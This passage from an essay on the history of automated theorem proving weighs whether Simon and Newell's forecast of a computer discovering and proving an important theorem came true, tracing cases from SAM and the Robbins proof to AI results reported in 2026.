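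McCune posted corrections to Kolata's story, most of them small, on the website of Argonne National Laboratory. The story had given Tarski the wrong first name and university, and had described Wos as McCune's supervisor, when both were staff members of the same division. Only one correction bears on the forecast. Kolata had written that the conjectures computers had proved before were "easy to prove", and McCune answered that many of the earlier proofs were quite difficult. So the "first toehold" was an exaggeration, even leaving aside SAM's theorem of 1966.

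### Verdicts in favour

Beeson gave the plainest verdict: "On December 10, 1996, Simon's prediction came true." (That is the date of the newspaper story, not of the proof.) But he paraphrased the forecast as saying that computers would "prove new mathematical theorems", which leaves out "discover" and "important". On that wording, SAM had a good claim to have fulfilled the forecast before the deadline. Beeson mentions SAM in a footnote and notes that its theorem fell within the ten years, but doesn't explain why it doesn't count. Presumably he excluded it because a mathematician was guiding the program.

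In the fourth edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig write more cautiously that the chess and theorem forecasts came true, "or approximately true", within 40 years instead of ten. They too word the theorem forecast more loosely, requiring only that a machine prove a "significant" theorem. They attribute Simon's overconfidence to the early programs' good results on simple examples, which mostly did not carry over to harder problems.

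In June 1994, more than two years before EQP's proof, Simon already considered his forecast of a computer-proved theorem fulfilled. In *Herbert A. Simon*, an interview for *Omni* magazine (Stewart 1994), he was asked about the rosy predictions of AI researchers. He replied that all four of his except the one about chess had come true within the ten years, though one could quibble about the word "most" in the psychology forecast. He remembered the theorem forecast, the second of the four, as "a significant mathematical theorem would be proved by a computer", but did not name the theorem. The one SAM proved is a possible candidate, but few mathematicians would have called it significant.

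In September 1998, after EQP's proof, Simon told Rapaport by email that he regarded the predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that, in an equivalent position, he would make them again for the same reasons. He did not mention the Robbins problem in that exchange either. Simon was judging his own predictions, so his verdict carries little weight, but his paraphrase of them is useful evidence of what he had meant.

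### Was the theorem important?

On the day of the *Times* story, Burkhead objected on a mailing list that the problem lay "on the fringe between mathematics proper and mathematical logic". He added that proving a theorem about Boolean algebra is different from proving one in complex analysis. McCune's statement that he knew of few theoretical applications and no practical ones supports his objection.

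The argument that the Robbins problem was important rests on its age and on the people who had tried to solve it, above all Tarski. Their failure is good evidence that the problem was hard, and Tarski's interest is some evidence that it was worth solving. Age alone is weaker evidence of importance, since a problem can stay open for sixty years partly because few people need the answer.

Colton's survey of the field up to 2002, *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, suggests that a result may be important because it has applications in its own area, because many other results follow from it, because it connects areas that seemed unrelated, or because an ingenious step in its proof works elsewhere. The Robbins theorem does poorly on all of these criteria. It gives a slightly shorter set of axioms for Boolean algebra, and McCune himself wrote that people who studied the proofs had gained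 little insight from them. Colton nonetheless calls the theorem important, without arguing for it. Marciszewski's claim that the solution is among the most important events in automated reasoning is easier to defend, because that field is much smaller than mathematics.

### Did EQP discover a theorem?

EQP proved a conjecture that Robbins had already stated, as Burkhead pointed out at once. Sullivan (1997) applied this point to the forecast in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*. He called the Robbins result the closest match he could think of, but added that the program did not "discover" the theorem.

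Colton made the same objection. He concluded that, as of 2002, it was difficult to claim that a computer had both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians would call important. EQP had proved a theorem without discovering it, while a program named Graffiti had discovered theorems without proving them. Graffiti deals with graphs, which are networks of points and connecting lines. It proposes that one sum of numerical properties never exceeds another, and drops the proposal if any graph in its database is an exception. More than 60 papers investigate its conjectures, but people had to find the proofs.

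Another program, NumbersWithNames, produced the conjecture that if the divisors of a whole number add up to a prime, then the number of divisors is also prime. For example, the five divisors of 16 (1, 2, 4, 8 and 16) add up to 31. Here too, people supplied the proof.

Some programs had both discovered and proved results, but only minor ones. The Argonne group generated candidate equations exhaustively and used Otter to test whether any of them could replace all the usual axioms of group theory. Colton's own program, HR, invented concepts, looked for patterns in examples and passed its conjectures to Otter. One of its theorems is that in a certain kind of multiplication table, a times b equals b times a only when a and b are the same. Colton allowed that such results might turn out to be important later.

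Colton's account of the Robbins problem contains two slips. He prints the Huntington equation as the one Robbins proposed, but Huntington had dealt with that equation in 1933, so there would have been nothing left to solve. He also calls Otter the successor of EQP, when EQP descends from Otter, as Dean and Naibo correctly say. Neither slip affects his verdict, which depends only on people having proposed the conjecture.

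The wording of the printed forecast favours the strict reading, that discovering a theorem means more than finding its proof. The forecast says "discover and prove", and "and prove" would add almost nothing if discovering a theorem just meant finding its proof. Ordinary usage also supports the critics. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s, but nobody says that he discovered it. Simon's own statements favour the loose reading, that "discover" may mean finding the proof. He had described the Logic Theorist as discovering proofs, and his 1994 paraphrase of the forecast mentions only proving.

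### How much did people do?

Colton thought the forecast had failed mainly because it assumed that a computer would find an important conjecture and prove it on its own. In practice, people did much of the work even when a prover succeeded. The mathematician Ranganathan Padmanabhan obtained many new theorems with Otter but never ran the program himself. He sent his conjectures to McCune, who adjusted the settings, ran the searches and emailed back the proofs.

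The human contributions to solving the Robbins problem were Winker's lemmas, Wos's plan of attack and McCune's settings. According to Obermiller, Wos defended the plan from a gambler's point of view and admitted that it would teach Winker no mathematics. Dean and Naibo stress that EQP proved only a substitute that Winker had shown to be sufficient, not the original statement. They describe Winker's proof as done by a person without a computer, but Obermiller, Colton and McCune all report that programs had helped him.

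This objection is weaker than the one about discovery. One of McCune's searches derived the Huntington equation directly, without Winker's lemmas. That search still depended on McCune's settings and on Huntington's 1933 theorem, but a human proof could have relied on that theorem too. The forecast also does not require the computer to work alone. Mathematicians routinely use other people's lemmas, and a student who proves a theorem by following an adviser's suggestion still gets credit for it.

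### Brute force

Six days after the *Times* story, Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, reposted an older essay on chess and mathematics. He remarked that the Robbins proof gave him no reason to add to it. The essay compared brute-force proofs to a database of chess endgames, which gives the result of every position but no plan. He argued that mathematicians value a proof for its ideas, and that a brute-force proof contributes only the fact that the theorem is true.

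One of his examples comes from ring theory. A ring has addition and multiplication that obey most of the usual laws, but xy may differ from yx. Suppose that x² = x for every x. Then (x + x)² = x + x, which expands to 4x = 2x, so x + x = 0. Likewise (x + y)² = x + y expands to x + xy + yx + y = x + y, so xy + yx = 0. Since xy + xy is also 0, xy = yx.

Provers can find arguments like this one, and Dubuque accepted that they could also handle other small powers. But Nathan Jacobson had proved the same conclusion for rings in which every x equals some higher power of itself, even if the power differs from one x to the next. His proof relies on a deep theory of the structure of rings, and Dubuque doubted that brute force could ever produce anything like it.

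Dean and Naibo (2024) made the objection more precise. They use "brute force" to mean generating candidates and testing each until one works. This suits statements of the form "there is a number with this property", where one example is enough for a proof and a mechanical check can recognise it. Logicians call these Σ⁰₁ statements and consider their logical complexity low. The Robbins conjecture is equivalent to the Σ⁰₁ statement that the first Winker condition can be derived from the Robbins axioms. A program can list all possible derivations and check them in turn.

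Many famous conjectures have a different form. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A search could refute it by finding an exception, but no amount of checking even numbers could prove it. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of primes, is equivalent to a statement of the same kind.

Dean and Naibo concede the difficulty that any theorem that follows from accepted axioms has a proof, and a program can search for that proof too. The remaining difference is whether a true statement is guaranteed to have a proof. If every Robbins algebra is Boolean, a derivation from the three axioms must exist, so a complete search would eventually find it. A statement about whole numbers, however, can be true without having a proof from a given set of axioms.

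They also describe EQP's procedure as complete, but super-0 and the length limit made the successful search of October 1996 incomplete. It was therefore heuristic in the sense of 1957. Simon complained to Colton that complete methods had largely replaced heuristics in theorem proving, which is hardly a fair description of this search. (Colton dates the remark to 2002. It must be earlier, because The New York Times (2001) published Simon's obituary in February of the previous year.)

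Beeson gives the proof's length as fifteen lines and notes that, because people could easily check it, nobody disputed its acceptability as they had with the proof of the four-colour theorem. EQP therefore produced a real proof, but this does not answer Dubuque's complaint that such proofs teach little, which McCune's own remark about insight largely supports. Simon and Newell, however, predicted a theorem and a proof without specifying how much anyone should learn from them.

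### The results of 2026

In 2024 Dean and Naibo knew of no high-profile open question, such as the Riemann hypothesis or the Navier–Stokes problem, that a computer could reasonably be credited with settling. They suggested that such a success "may still be a long way off", but AI settled both problems in 2026.

The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can "blow up", producing infinite speeds from a smooth start. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that they can, under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *“Why would you ruin your career?”* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. This dispute resembles the one over Winker's lemmas,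 except that here the two sides disagree about what happened.

The Riemann hypothesis took a little longer. In early September, Nautilus' *The Elegance of a Stupid Question* (2026) reported that Anthropic's model Claude had made real progress on it but had not solved it. A proof found with AI followed in November. That proof is a counterexample to Dean and Naibo's expectation, since no search for a single numerical example could have proved the hypothesis.

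These theorems are clearly important, but like the Robbins theorem, they do not meet the strict reading of "discover". Bernhard Riemann had stated his hypothesis more than 160 years earlier, and the official Navier–Stokes problem already listed blow-up under a smooth force among the possible answers.

Refuting a conjecture comes closer to discovery, because the program proves the opposite of what people had proposed. In May 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n, as the number of such pairs does in a square grid. The model found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n raised to a fixed exponent greater than 1.

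Nautilus reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, was less impressed by the method. He argued that a computer could reach a counterexample without deep insight, by trying many things and getting lucky, which is the same brute-force objection applied to a much better-known problem.

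The best test of the strict reading is a result about matrices, or rectangular grids of numbers. The school method of multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ arithmetic operations. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the lowest power of n that faster methods can approach for very large matrices. Over decades, researchers had lowered the best known upper bound from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25, as Andreas Maier (2026) reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*.

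People had asked what the exponent was, but the expected answer was different. The statement "the exponent is 9/4" was therefore not an old conjecture like Robbins's. The result came in two parts, however. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and the November paper added the proof that no method can do better. In between, anyone could have guessed that 9/4 was the final answer, though the number came from OpenAI's method. Gowers's point about luck does not apply to the second part, which concerns every possible method and so cannot follow from finding one good example.

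The forecast does not require the computer to choose the question as well, though a still stricter reader could insist on it. That requirement would disqualify much of what human mathematicians do.

The table uses the strict reading, under which a program discovers a theorem only if it supplies both the statement and the proof. "New" means nobody had proved the theorem before. Only SAM's result came before the ten-year deadline.

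| Result | Discover | Prove | Important | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM's lattice theorem, 1966 | Partly: the program derived the key equation, but a mathematician saw what it implied | Partly: a mathematician guided the program | No: little known outside lattice theory | Yes |
| Four-colour theorem, 1976 | No: an old conjecture | Partly: the computer checked cases that people had set | Yes | Yes |
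| Robbins theorem, 1996 | No: Robbins's conjecture | Yes, with Winker's lemmas | Disputed | Yes |
| Unit distances, May 2026 | Partly: the opposite of Erdős's conjecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up, September 2026 | No: already listed as a possible answer | Yes, though credit for the method is in dispute | Yes | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | No: Riemann's conjecture | Yes, with AI | Yes | Yes |
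| Matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4, November 2026 | Yes: people asked the question but expected another answer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
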